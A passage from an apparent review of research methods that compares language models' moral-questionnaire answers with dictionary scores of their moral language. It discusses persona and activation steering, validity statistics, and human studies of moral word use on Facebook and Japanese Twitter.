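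Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most robust model, also had one of the oddest profiles. Without a persona, it scored 2.0 on care, loyalty and authority, 2.5 on purity and 3.0 on fairness, while the average model scored above 4 on both care and fairness. Costa and colleagues left out the attention check, but the model's answers changed with the persona, so it wasn't just giving the same number every time.

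### Attempts to steer the Norwegian answers

Andersen and Dichas tried to shift models' scores on specific foundations by giving them personas. They wrote an individualizing persona who cares about suffering and fair treatment, and a binding persona who values loyalty, institutions and tradition. They then added the increase in binding scores under the binding persona to the increase in individualizing scores under the individualizing persona. On foundation scales that run from 6 to 36, this total was 32.6 points for Gemma 4, 21.9 for Qwen3-14B and 20.0 for Qwen3-8B. It was below 2 for two of the models that had failed the attention check.

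The three responsive models clearly processed the items and related them to the persona. But the personas nearly paraphrase the questionnaire, so a model can give the expected answers by matching descriptions to statements. The result is therefore not evidence that the model's values changed.

Giving Qwen3-8B the plainer persona of a randomly chosen Norwegian raised its chance of passing the attention check on the reversed scale from about 30% to 98%. Andersen and Dichas connect this with a warning by Sanne Peereboom and colleagues about "cognitive phantoms", traits that a questionnaire appears to measure in a model but that the model doesn't have. In this case, the questionnaire seems to have measured something coherent only after the model was given a persona.

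The models were also steered with *activation addition*, which runs two contrasting sentences through a model, subtracts the internal activity produced by one from that produced by the other, and adds the difference back while the model answers. With a contrast between loyalty and betrayal, Gemma 4's loyalty score rose by 5.7 points, but authority rose by 8.4 and purity by 5.9, while care and fairness each fell by nearly 8. Steering in the opposite direction should have lowered loyalty but raised it by 1.0. In the two larger Qwen models, the differences between foundations almost disappeared.

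The push towards betrayal also cut Gemma 4's squared distance from the average Norwegian from 5.42 to 1.87, mostly by lowering its high care and fairness scores. As with the models that gave flat answers, closeness to the human average proves little. Andersen and Dichas used only one pair of sentences per contrast, one layer of the network and one strength of push, so a better version of the method might isolate a single foundation.

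### Principles against cases in GPT-4 and Claude 2.1

Comparing a model's answers on two questionnaires is another way to test whether they mean anything. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), Nunes, Almeida and colleagues gave the MFQ-30 and 68 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes to four models, all long since replaced. Each run included both tests in one conversation, with 100 runs for each order of the tests. Llama 2's answers were too wordy for it to finish, and Gemini Pro gave almost no usable answers, which left GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The researchers treated each valid run as if it were one human participant.

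| Respondents | Average alpha, MFQ-30 | Average alpha, vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

The paper describes both models as reasonably consistent within each test. GPT-4's results support this, although its MFQ alphas were higher when the MFQ was given first. But Claude 2.1's alpha of 0.46 is well below the usual standard.

They then used the five MFQ scores to predict how wrong a respondent would find each kind of violation. In Clifford and colleagues' human data, the scores explained 17 to 38% of the variation in the vignette ratings, and the score for the matching foundation was always a significant predictor. For the models, the scores explained less than 8% in nearly every case, and about 10% at most. Claude 2.1's purity score predicted its ratings of every kind of violation, including cruelty and cheating. For GPT-4,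 loyalty was the only foundation whose score predicted the ratings of its matching violations.

Nunes and colleagues conclude that the models endorse values in the abstract and fail to apply them to cases. Their regressions don't quite show this, because they compare runs of one model with one another. Suppose a model holds a value of strength $V$, and its scores on the two tests are $X = V + e$ and $Y = V + u$, where $e$ and $u$ are unrelated random errors. Then

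$$\operatorname{Cov}(X, Y) = \operatorname{Var}(V).$$

People differ in how much they value loyalty ($V$), so the two scores correlate across people. If a model has exactly the same values in every run, $V$ doesn't vary and the correlation is zero, so the model fails this test even if it applies its principles perfectly.

Random error can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-4's alpha of 0.81 means that its answers on a foundation rose and fell together from run to run, yet these differences didn't carry over to the vignettes later in the same conversation. A run that begins with high numbers may tend to continue with them until the format changes. The consistency would then come from how the model uses the scale and have no moral content. A fairer test would give both questionnaires to many models, or to one model under many personas, so that there are real differences to carry over.

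"Low convergent validity" describes what Nunes and colleagues found more accurately than "hypocrisy" does. A hypocrite normally professes a standard to look good and then breaks it, but these models only rated principles and then scenes, and neither rating was an action. Nunes and colleagues concede that their definition is largely stipulative and that "deception" probably doesn't describe what the models do. They argue that a model's statements are all we have, so a declared value that its judgments contradict is pretence enough. But scores with the same name can also disagree because the tests differ. De Buck and Pauwels compared students' scores on the short MFQ with their scores on a scale that asks how much money people would need to violate each foundation. Matching scores correlated at only 0.32 to 0.50, which wouldn't justify calling the students hypocrites.

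Later work relies on the stronger reading. Ye and colleagues cite the paper as evidence of a gap between test scores and real-world behaviour, but the vignettes are also a rating task and don't measure real-world behaviour.

### Agreement across nine questionnaires

In *MOSAIC*, Coppolillo and Ferrara (2026) went well beyond moral foundations, combining the MFQ-2 with four online games about ethical dilemmas and eight other questionnaires on subjects such as empathy, psychopathy and general values. They gave all 642 items to Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B five times.

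The models were very consistent within each test. The standard deviation of their MFQ-2 totals was at most 1.4 points. Some correlations between tests matched those in people, with care correlating positively with empathy and negatively with psychopathy. Most of the other correlations found in people were missing or reversed. Loyalty correlated negatively with valuing tradition, and equality correlated negatively with valuing egalitarianism, even though the two are nearly the same. Care correlated positively with a preference for some social groups to dominate others.

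Coppolillo and Ferrara argue that noise can't explain the reversals because each model's answers barely varied. But that consistency also makes the correlations weaker evidence. If five runs of each of the three models are almost identical, the fifteen runs contain little more information than three respondents would. With so few respondents, a single unusual one can determine the sign of a correlation. Gemini scored much lower than the other two models on equality, so any scale on which it scored higher than they did would tend to correlate negatively with equality. The human correlations, by contrast, come from large samples. Coppolillo and Ferrara say that they ran the models to validate the benchmark, and don't offer general conclusions about how models behave.

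Comparing one model's self-description with its choices avoids this problem. Gemini had the highest score of the three models for empathic concern. In a game about who should receive a $100 donation, it chose itself over others in most of the relevant scenarios, while Qwen never did. Gemini's choices conflict with its self-description, though it is hard to know what choosing itself means for a program that has no use for the money.

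## What agreement means, and how much of it is found in people

Agreement between word scores and questionnaire scores for language models could mean any of three things. *Profile agreement* means that both methods rank the foundations in the same order within one model. *Model-order agreement* means that both rank a set of models in the same order on one foundation. *Change agreement* means that both scores move in the same direction when someone alters the model or its prompt.

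### How the three come apart

Suppose researchers give four models the MFQ, average the answers on its 0-to-5 scale, and score the models' essays with the eMFD. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Model | MFQ care | MFQ loyalty | eMFD care | eMFD loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 2.6 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| B | 4.3 | 2.9 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| C | 4.1 | 2.5 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| D | 3.9 | 2.8 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

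Every model scores higher on care than on loyalty by both methods, so on these two foundations the profiles agree perfectly. But the questionnaire ranks the models A, B, C, D on care, while the dictionary ranks them B, D, A, C. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. If $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models, it is

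$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6(4+1+1+4)}{4 \times 15} = 0.$$

A model's place in one ranking therefore doesn't help to predict its place in the other. A reader could cite this table to claim that chatbots favour care over loyalty, but whether they picked A or B as the most caring of the four would depend on the method.

Change agreement, where both methods' scores move in the same direction, is separate from agreement on ranking. If the researchers tell all four models to answer as a retired soldier, both loyalty scores might rise in every model, even though the two methods still rank the models differently. Or the two methods might rank the models identically, but the soldier persona might raise only the questionnaire scores because the models keep writing essays in their usual style.

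Change agreement is also easy to produce by accident. A persona prompt that nearly paraphrases the questionnaire, as Andersen and Dichas's did, also gives the model words to repeat in its essay. A description that mentions only a job, an age and a home town is a better test, because the model has to infer what such a person would value.

### Why profiles need a reference text

The profile agreement in the table is weaker than it looks, because higher care weights in the dictionary could produce it by themselves. To tell whether model A really dwells on care, a researcher needs to know how other texts score. If the reference texts have a mean of $\bar S_f$ and a standard deviation of $s_f$ on foundation $f$, the model's relative score is

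$$z_f = \frac{S_f - \bar S_f}{s_f}.$$

Suppose the reference texts average 0.13 on care and 0.06 on loyalty, with a standard deviation of 0.01 on both. Model A, which scores 0.12 on care and 0.08 on loyalty, is then one standard deviation below average on care and two above average on loyalty. Measured this way, it ranks higher on loyalty than on care, the reverse of its raw scores.

The result depends on the reference texts. People's answers to the same questions, at about the same length, are probably the best choice. If the questions are about hospitals, everyone's answers will contain words about suffering. Subtracting the average for people's answers removes most of this effect, which subtracting an average for news articles wouldn't do.

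Questionnaire scores have a milder version of the problem. All the items share a scale with labelled points, so a raw score has some meaning by itself, but people find some foundations easier to endorse than others. Norwegians average about 27 out of 36 on care and 20 on purity, so a model that scores 24 on both is below the Norwegian average on care and above it on purity. A researcher who adjusts the word scores for human averages should do the same with the questionnaire scores. Otherwise, only the word scores will show how the model differs from people.

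### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Two methods may rank models in the same order on authority without measuring authority. Some models might use more moral words of every kind and also give higher ratings to every questionnaire item. Their use of authority words would then correlate with their authority ratings, but also with their purity ratings.

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the *multitrait-multimethod matrix* to check whether different methods measure the same trait. It gives the correlations between all measurements of several traits, each measured by several methods. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero, which shows convergent validity. These correlations should also be higher than those between different traits, which is the test of discriminant validity.

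Data from Japan can fill in such a matrix for people. Matsuo, Du and Sasahara (2021), in *Appraisal of the Fairness Moral Foundation Predicts the Language Use*, compared the MFQ-30 answers of 304 Twitter users with all their available tweets, an average of about 4,100 per person. They scored the tweets with a Japanese version of the original MFD, combining virtue and vice words. These are the correlations for fairness and authority:

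| | MFQ fairness | MFQ authority | Fairness words | Authority words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFQ fairness | – | | | |
| MFQ authority | 0.56 | – | | |
| Fairness words | **0.22** | −0.09 | – | |
| Authority words | 0.24 | **−0.02** | 0.77 | – |

The two correlations in bold should be high, but the highest correlations are between different foundations measured by the same method (0.56 on the questionnaire and 0.77 in the tweets). People's fairness scores predicted their use of authority words (0.24) slightly better than their use of fairness words (0.22), and their authority scores predicted neither.

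Agreement was no better across all five foundations. Different foundations correlated with each other at an average of 0.62 on the questionnaire and 0.57 in the tweets. Between the questionnaire and the tweets, the average correlation was 0.08, both for matching foundations and for different ones. The number of loyalty words a person tweeted correlated more strongly with their fairness score on the questionnaire (0.25) than with their loyalty score (0.03).

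In Matsuo and colleagues' study, the five questionnaire scores together explained 8 to 11% of the variation in people's use of each kind of moral word. For all five kinds, people with higher fairness scores used more of the words, and people with higher authority scores used fewer. Much of this came from one item in each score. Of the six fairness items, only the one about whether someone was denied their rights predicted moral words. Of the six authority items, only "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn" predicted them, and it did so for every foundation except purity.

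The paper suggests that fairness may be central to all moral judgment, or that Japanese morality may be becoming more Western. The result could also have a more ordinary explanation, since people who care about rights may tweet more about public affairs, where words from all five lists are common. The negative result for authority needs particular caution. Authority scores on their own had almost no correlation with word use, and they predicted fewer moral words only when the analysis held constant the other scores, which overlap heavily with authority.

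The same matrix for language models would need many models, several foundations and both methods. A study that reports only the correlation between the two methods on each foundation can't rule out that some models are more moralistic on every foundation, both in their writing and in their questionnaire answers.

### How noise and small samples limit the result

The correction for unreliability that raised the Norwegian correlations also works in reverse. If two measures have reliabilities $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$, the correlation a study should expect is

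$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}.$$

If the word scores have a reliability of 0.5 and the questionnaire 0.7, a perfect correlation between them would appear as about 0.59, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.30.

A reliability of 0.7 is roughly what the MFQ achieves with people, but it may be too generous for models. Reliability depends on how much the respondents differ as well as on how noisy the test is. The four invented models have MFQ care scores between 3.9 and 4.5, with a variance of about 0.067. Suppose that harmless rewording shifts a model's score with a standard deviation of 0.2, which gives an error variance of 0.04. The reliability is then

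$$1 - \frac{0.04}{0.067} \approx 0.40.$$

Chatbots that all score high on care are hard to rank on it by any method, because measurement error can change their order. The same error would hardly matter among people, whose scores vary much more.

Small samples are the other difficulty. Profile agreement compares only five foundations, which can be ordered in 120 ways. If one method's order were random, it would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching the other's exactly and the same chance of reversing it, so a perfect correlation is significant in the usual two-sided test at the 5% level ($p = 0.017$). Swapping a single pair of neighbouring foundations lowers the correlation to 0.9 and raises $p$ to 0.083, so no agreement short of a perfect match is statistically significant.

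Vaguer matches are even more likely to occur by chance. A random order puts care and fairness in the top two places one time in ten. Repeating the comparison with more models helps less than expected, because a dictionary with high care weights would push every model's profile in the same direction.

Agreement on how models rank can be tested on a larger sample, since researchers can add models. With four models, even identical rankings aren't significant in a two-sided test. With 16, the correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant. If the two methods were perfectly related but noise capped the correlation at 0.59, a study of 16 models would find a significant result only about two-thirds of the time.

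A failure to find agreement in such a study would therefore mean little. An observed correlation of zero across 16 models is compatible with true values from about −0.5 to 0.5. That range assumes the models are independent, but those in Kirgis's study clustered by company, and 16 models from four companies provide less information than 16 unrelated ones.

### Facebook posts and questionnaire scores

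How closely people's words match their questionnaire answers suggests roughly what to expect from models. The available studies test whether people who score higher on a foundation also use more of its words, which is the human counterpart of model-order agreement.

The largest study, *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language* (2021), used Facebook posts. Brendan Kennedy, Mohammad Atari and colleagues collected 107,798 status updates, about 40 per person, from 2,691 English speakers who had also taken the MFQ. They tried a range of text-analysis methods to predict each person's five MFQ scores from their posts, and tested each method on people whose data they had not used to train it.

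Purity was the easiest foundation to predict, with 21% of the variation explained, and fairness was the hardest, with 4%. These figures correspond to correlations of about 0.46 and 0.20 between predicted and actual scores. So people's posts contain information about their moral concerns, but much more about some foundations than others.

Most of that information was not in moral words. The paper's 2020 preprint reports that exclusively moral language is "not a great predictor" of people's moral concerns. People who scored high on purity tended to share religious and spiritual content, while those who scored high on fairness were only slightly more likely to post about social justice and equality. People who scored high on care, loyalty or authority tended to use a mixture of social language.

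*Secret Keepers* (Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues, 2024) used the same Facebook data and reported how each MFD 2.0 word list correlated with scores on its own foundation. The list of purity virtues correlated with purity scores at 0.21, the list of care virtues with care scores at 0.09, and the two authority lists with authority scores at 0.04 and 0.05. The loyalty lists, the fairness lists and the list of care vices had no significant correlation with their foundations.

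The best of these lists explains only about 4% of the variation in purity scores, while the best method that uses the whole text explains 21%. For the other foundations, the dictionary explains less than 1% of the variation in scores.

Sourati and colleagues also counted categories of ordinary words in people's posts, using the general word-counting program LIWC. These categories often correlated with moral scores more strongly than the moral word lists did. Words about family, religion and social life each correlated with authority scores at 0.16, at least three times as strongly as the authority lists, which include words such as "obey" and "respect". Loyalty scores correlated with religious words at 0.12 and family words at 0.11, but showed no link to the loyalty lists.

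The direction of some links also depends on the analysis. The authority *vice* list, which includes "disobey" and "chaos", had a small positive correlation with authority scores, which makes sense if people who value order complain about disorder. But in *The Relationship between Moral Concerns and Language*, a conference poster on 2,688 people, Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2020) found that vice language was associated with lower authority scores. They seem to have combined the vice words of all the foundations, so both findings can be right. They also found that virtue language was associated with higher care and purity scores, which is consistent with the later figures.

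The strong result for purity may reflect religion more than purity as a whole. The MFQ's purity items refer to God and chastity, and the dictionary's purity virtues include "sacred" and "divine". Religious people will agree with the items and use the words. Chatbots rarely talk about their own religious lives, so this link, the strongest one in people, may be among the least likely to appear in models.

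### Writing about morality on request

People on Facebook write about whatever they like, whereas researchers usually ask a model moral questions. A Japanese study comes closer to how researchers test models. In *Development and Validation of the Japanese Moral Foundations Dictionary*, Matsuo, Sasahara and colleagues (2018) asked 386 people to list as many situations upholding or violating each foundation as they could. The participants, who probably include the Twitter users from the later study, wrote 16,033 sentences and also filled in the MFQ.

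The dictionary identified topics well. Descriptions of each of the five foundations, such as harm, contained more words from that foundation than from any other. The dictionary was much worse at measuring how much the writers valued each foundation.

| Foundation | Situations listed | Total words written | Dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care (harm) | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Fairness | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
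| Loyalty | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Authority | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Purity | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

Each number is a correlation with the writer's MFQ score for that foundation. All three correlations were significant only for care and fairness. Matsuo and colleagues suggest that people who value a foundation have a better-organised idea of it and so find examples more easily. They also suspect that the MFQ measures the binding foundations poorly in Japan.

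For every foundation, the total number of words people wrote predicted their questionnaire score better than their use of the dictionary's words did. This may reflect moral concern, as the paper proposes, but it may also reflect effort or enthusiasm, because someone who takes the task seriously might write more and also give higher ratings. A study of models could have the same problem.

The task also told everyone which foundation to write about. A person who doesn't see purity as a moral concern can still describe a violation of it in the right vocabulary, and so can a chatbot. Questions that let writers choose which concerns to raise are a better way to find out what they value.

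The Facebook result and the two Japanese ones differ on which foundation has the strongest link. Purity had the strongest on Facebook, but it had no link in the Japanese tweets (0.004) and an insignificant one in the Japanese descriptions. Fairness had no significant dictionary link on Facebook but the strongest one in the tweets. The studies differ in language, culture, dictionary and task, so it is impossible to tell which of these explains the disagreement. None of the three used the eMFD, so its scores have no comparable human benchmark.

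### How often people talk about morality

One possible reason for the weak links is that people don't use much moral language in ordinary life. A phone app recorded short snippets of 542 people's days, and research assistants found content related to the five foundations in only 3.9% of 50,961 transcribed snippets. Adding general talk of right and wrong raised this to 4.7%. In 111,886 Facebook posts, a trained classifier found moral content in 2.2%. People seem to overestimate how much moral language they use. When researchers asked a separate group of 581 American adults in several different ways, the answers averaged 21.5% of daily conversations.

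Part of the gap arises because people estimated a share of conversations, not a share of snippets. A conversation that turns to morality for one minute counts in full, but most snippets from it would contain nothing moral. People also recall arguments more easily than talk about lunch. Even so, a roughly fivefold difference is a reason to be cautious about self-reports, since these people were describing how they talk, which is easier to observe than what they value.

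The estimates were more accurate about which concerns come up most. People thought that care was the most common moral topic, followed by fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Care came first in the recordings, but purity came ahead of fairness, largely because one group was taking part in a study of meditation. On Facebook, fairness made up 47.5% of the moral content and care 31.4%. So the profiles roughly match for whole groups, but the amounts differ widely. These were three separate sets of people, so we can't tell from these figures whether those who think they moralise most really do.

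If 2.2% of posts have moral content, a person with 40 Facebook posts would have written about one such post. A dictionary can't measure much about someone from one post, which makes the low correlations in the Facebook data less surprising. But the scarcity of moral posts can't be the whole explanation, because the Japanese Twitter users had written about 146,000 words each, and their loyalty, authority and purity scores still had almost no correlation with the matching words.

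Researchers can collect more text from a language model than from a person. Asking a model for a thousand answers to moral questions removes most of the random error caused by having too little text. It doesn't remove errors that repeat in every answer, such as counting a word the same way whichever position it supports.

### When a model rewrites the text

Many people now let a chatbot polish what they write, and experiments on this show what happens to the link between words and values when a model chooses the words. Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 rewrite the Facebook posts, either by rephrasing them or by correcting the grammar and syntax. They then recalculated the correlations between the new texts and the original authors' MFQ scores. These are the results for rephrasing:

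| MFD 2.0 list and matching MFQ score | Original posts | Gemini | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity virtue | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Care virtue | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Authority virtue | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Authority vice | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Gemini and GPT-3.5 left the purity and care links almost intact. Llama 2 roughly halved the purity link and nearly eliminated the care link. It also changed the texts' meaning the most, so some of the loss may come from looser paraphrasing. With the grammar prompt, which allowed fewer changes, Llama 2's figures were 0.18 for purity and 0.08 for care.

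A later version of the work, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, reports how well classifiers could tell whether an author scored high or low on a foundation. Their average F1 score fell from 0.640 on the original texts to 0.578 on the rewritten ones. Random guessing would have scored 0.521, so rewriting removed about half of the classifiers' advantage over chance. Some links between foundation scores and word categories also disappeared. Loyalty scores were still associated with words about family and belonging, but no longer with words about friends.

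Sourati and colleagues also found that rewriting posts made their writers look more moral. When rewriting changed a classifier's verdict from right to wrong, the classifier usually overestimated the writer's moral concern. The shift was largest for care, at about one and a half standard deviations, and smaller for purity, fairness and loyalty. The researchers suggest that training with human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer, may have taught the models to write in a more caring way.

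With Gemini and GPT-3.5, the texts suggested more care overall, but authors who scored higher on care still used more care words, to about the same degree as before. A model can therefore raise the level of care in everyone's texts without changing how the authors rank. If all chatbots share a caring style, we will learn little about any one of them from their average level of care words, but the differences between them might still be informative.

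These experiments test how well a model preserves someone else's values, and the posts gave it a lot to preserve. A chatbot asked to write as a conservative grandmother has only that short description to go on, so its own habits probably influence its word choice more. This is a reason to expect change agreement to be weaker in a model's essays than in its questionnaire answers, which follow personas closely.

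### What it is fair to ask of models

In people, dictionary counts of moral words correlate with the matching questionnaire score at about 0.2 for purity on Facebook and for fairness on Japanese Twitter, and otherwise at about 0.1 or close to zero. Methods that use the whole text reach about 0.46 at best. A correlation of about 0.2 would therefore be a good result for a dictionary applied to a language model's text. A correlation below 0.8 doesn't show that one of the methods is broken, because people don't reach 0.8 either and measurement error would probably rule it out anyway.

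It is reasonable to expect the two methods to agree somewhat more in models than in people, because researchers can give every model the same questions and collect as much text as they like. But chatbots differ little from one another, which would lower the correlation. The size of the correlation matters less than whether word scores for a foundation correlate more strongly with ratings of that foundation than with ratings of others, a pattern the Japanese tweets did not show. If models' use of authority words tracks their authority ratings no better than their fairness ratings, a correlation of 0.3 between the two authority scores is not evidence that either method measures authority.

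A study needs nearly 200 respondents for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, and most researchers can't test that many models. Personas can supply more data from each model. Costa and colleagues gave each of their models 100 persona descriptions, and with 100 pairs of scores a correlation of 0.2 just reaches significance. A researcher could have one model answer the MFQ and write essays under every persona, then check whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together. This would test change agreement within one model, but it wouldn't show which of two models gives more weight to authority when neither has a persona.

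The level of agreement found in people is also too low for one score to stand in for the other. If two measures correlate at 0.2 and have roughly bell-shaped distributions, the model with the higher word score will also have the higher questionnaire score in about 56% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. At a correlation of 0.46, this rises to about 65%. A company that wants to know which of two chatbots puts more weight on authority would still have to decide whether it means weight in word use or in questionnaire answers, and measure that directly.

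## Studies that compare models' moral language with their ratings

No published study appears to have scored a set of language models with both a moral dictionary and the MFQ and then correlated the results, so the evidence on agreement is mostly indirect. Some studies use both methods but report the results separately. Others each use only one method, but their sets of models overlap.

### Reasoning and questionnaire profiles in several languages

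*One Model, Many Morals* comes closest to comparing models' moral language with their ratings, because its researchers applied the eMFD to models' reasoning and also gave models the MFQ. The first version of the paper covers seven models in English, Chinese, German, Hindi, Spanish and Urdu. The second covers 13 open-weight models and replaces German and Urdu with Arabic and Russian.

The models judged whether acts in short moral scenarios were permissible and explained their reasoning step by step. The researchers treated each sentence as one step, scored it with a translated eMFD, and tracked the five foundation scores across steps. In the second version, they did this for one model, Qwen3.5-27B. Separately, they gave the models the MFQ in each language, using several prompt wordings, and combined the answers into one profile per language.

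In the second version, the reasoning and questionnaire results don't match well. Fairness scored particularly high in the reasoning, most of all in English, while care was the foundation that scored high in most languages on the questionnaire. The clearest conflict seems to be in Hindi, where purity scores were generally weaker in the reasoning than in other languages but stood out as high on the questionnaire.

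Both Hindi results could still be right, because the word scores compare Hindi with other languages, while the questionnaire result compares purity with the other foundations within Hindi. The word scores also come from a single model, and the questionnaire profile from many. The high fairness scores may reflect the eMFD's weights more than the model's reasoning, since the paper doesn't compare them with any reference text.

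According to a note in the second version, the MFQ figure and its description still come from the earlier set of languages, although the description discusses Arabic and Russian. Hindi and English are in both sets, so those comparisons are the most reliable. The researchers treat the MFQ results as a secondary check and put more trust in the models' decisions. The study is therefore weak evidence on whether the profiles agree, but it points towards disagreement.

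In another comparison in the first version, the researchers scored the wording of each scenario with the eMFD and tested which foundations predicted that the models would call the act permissible. They then repeated the analysis with estimated MFQ-2 scores. To get these estimates, they trained a program to predict six MFQ-2 scores from a dilemma and a chosen action, using English dilemmas from UniMoral, a dataset that records people's choices and values.

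Both analyses linked care with permissible verdicts in Chinese, German, Hindi and Spanish, and authority with impermissible verdicts in Chinese and Urdu. They conflicted on loyalty. In Spanish, loyalty words in the scenario predicted that the models would reject the act, but a higher estimated loyalty score predicted acceptance. Purity had a uniquely strong effect in English when measured by word scores, and a positive effect across languages, especially in Hindi and German, when measured by the estimated scores.

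The word scores describe the question's wording, and the estimates reflect how people who made a given choice tend to fill in the MFQ-2, so neither measures the model's own words or ratings. The researchers used the estimates to predict the model's choice, but that choice was partly used to produce them, so some of the link follows from how the estimates were calculated. Even so, replacing the dictionary with a questionnaire-based score reversed the apparent role of loyalty in the same decisions.

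### Political personas and moral words

Two early studies each tested one half of change agreement by giving liberal and conservative personas to OpenAI's GPT-3 models, the predecessors of ChatGPT. One measured how the models' words changed, and the other measured how their questionnaire answers changed.

Simmons (2022), in *Moral Mimicry*, had four language models justify moral verdicts. Each prompt described a situation and ended with a line, written "as a liberal" or "as a conservative", that introduced the arguments for why the act was moral or immoral. The 3,000 situations came from two collections of everyday moral scenarios, and pairing each with two personas and two verdicts gave 12,000 prompts. Three OpenAI models (text-davinci-001, 002 and 003) and Meta's OPT-30B completed each prompt once, in at most about 50 words.

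The prompt specified the verdict, and each persona argued both sides equally often. The scores therefore show which considerations a model brings up as a liberal or a conservative, but they can't show what it approves of in either role.

Simmons scored the justifications with the MFD, MFD 2.0 and the eMFD, ignoring the difference between virtue and vice words. The score for a foundation was its share of all the moral content in the text:

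$$P_f = \frac{w_f}{\sum_g w_g}, \qquad \Delta_f = P_f^{\text{liberal}} - P_f^{\text{conservative}}.$$

For the two older dictionaries, $w_f$ is the number of words that match foundation $f$, and for the eMFD it is the sum of the words' weights on $f$. A positive $\Delta_f$ means the foundation makes up a larger share of the moral content when the model writes as a liberal.

A foundation's share of the moral words in a text can fall even when its word count stays the same. If a justification has three care words and one authority word, care's share is 75%. A second authority word lowers it to 60%. Because the five shares add up to 100%, a persona that raises one foundation's share must lower at least one other, whereas it can raise all five scores on a questionnaire.

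The theory predicts that care and fairness will have larger shares in the liberal persona's texts, and loyalty, authority and purity in the conservative persona's. Simmons tested this with 60 average effects, one for each combination of four models, three dictionaries and five foundations. Forty-nine went in the predicted direction, and the other 11 were all smaller than one percentage point. The 60 effects aren't independent, because a larger share for one foundation leaves less for the others and because the dictionaries scored the same texts. But both personas wrote about the same situations, so a difference in topic can't explain the pattern.

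That control matters because topic affects the scores. In a separate test, Simmons gave text-davinci-002 a set of 1,300 actions, each of which human annotators had unanimously linked to a single foundation. For all five foundations, the model used more of a foundation's words when the action was linked to that foundation.

The persona effect was more reliable for some foundations than for others. Simmons tried five wordings of the prompt with each of the three dictionaries, for 15 combinations. Care and authority moved in the predicted direction in all 15, and fairness did in 13. Purity moved that way with all five wordings under MFD 2.0, by one or two percentage points, but with only four under the eMFD and three under the MFD.

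The results for loyalty depended on the dictionary. With one of the two older dictionaries, the liberal persona used more loyalty language under every wording, the opposite of the prediction. With the other, it used less under three of the five wordings. The paper attributes both results to the original MFD, so one label must be wrong. With the eMFD, the liberal persona used the same amount of loyalty language or less under every wording. Whether these results agree with questionnaire scores for loyalty could therefore depend on the dictionary.

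### The same kind of persona on the questionnaire

In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) gave the MFQ-30 to four versions of GPT-3 and to Google's PaLM. Two of the GPT-3 versions, DaVinci2 and DaVinci3, are almost certainly the text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 that Simmons tested. The researchers assigned personas with plain instructions such as "You are politically liberal."

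The researchers asked each item 50 times. Every prompt included an example answer, such as a label for the sentence "The sky is blue", and they varied that label so that it wouldn't bias the results. They kept the majority answer to each item, then measured how far a model's five scores were from the average scores of a human group:

$$D = \sum_{f=1}^{5} |m_f - h_f|.$$

Here $m_f$ is the model's score on foundation $f$ and $h_f$ is the group's average. $D$ is 0 for identical profiles and can't exceed 25. The human data came from 1,613 internet volunteers, 7,226 American college students and 478 Korean college students, grouped by how they described their own politics.

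Without a persona, DaVinci2 was closer to conservatives than to liberals in all three samples. Among the internet volunteers, its distance was 1.23 from conservatives and 4.03 from liberals. Later studies, by contrast, found a liberal slant in newer models. The paper suggests that DaVinci2's training text may have leaned slightly conservative. But a model that gives similar ratings to everything, for whatever reason, will also resemble conservatives more than liberals, which could explain the result.

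The personas had mixed effects on DaVinci2. Each cell in this table gives DaVinci2's distance from the matching human group, first without the persona and then with it.

| Persona | Internet volunteers | American students | Korean students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 4.03 → 2.53 | 4.83 → 2.60 | 3.53 → 1.63 |
| Moderate | 1.48 → 1.48 | 2.98 → 1.88 | 2.88 → 1.58 |
| Conservative | 1.23 → 2.44 | 2.57 → 2.90 | 2.57 → 2.97 |

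In every sample, the liberal persona brought the model closer to liberals, while the conservative persona took it further from conservatives. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute the conservative result mainly to fairness, which the model rated lower with that persona even though real conservatives rate it fairly high. They suspect the model had learned a caricature of conservatism.

The other models, including DaVinci3, did not adapt to the personas in the same way. The evidence is a t-SNE plot, which reduces the five scores to two dimensions. Such plots usually show which points are neighbours but don't preserve distances well, so it is hard to tell how far a persona moved a model.

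The team also tested whether the prompts changed a simulated decision. They told DaVinci2 that it was talking to somebody collecting donations for Save the Children. If it agreed to donate, it could choose $10, $20, $50, $100 or $250. Besides the political personas, the team used five one-line prompts, each chosen because it had produced the highest score on one foundation relative to the others.

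| Prompt | Average donation |
|---|---|
| "You would sacrifice yourself for your country." (highest loyalty) | $144.87 |
| "You believe that some people are more important than others." (highest purity) | $112.45 |
| "You believe the rich and poor should be treated with equity." (highest fairness) | $108.07 |
| "You believe in traditional roles." (highest authority) | $97.71 |
| Politically liberal | $95.86 |
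| No prompt | $92.66 |
| "You do not like to cause harm." (highest care) | $88.09 |
| Politically moderate | $79.36 |
| Politically conservative | $23.93 |

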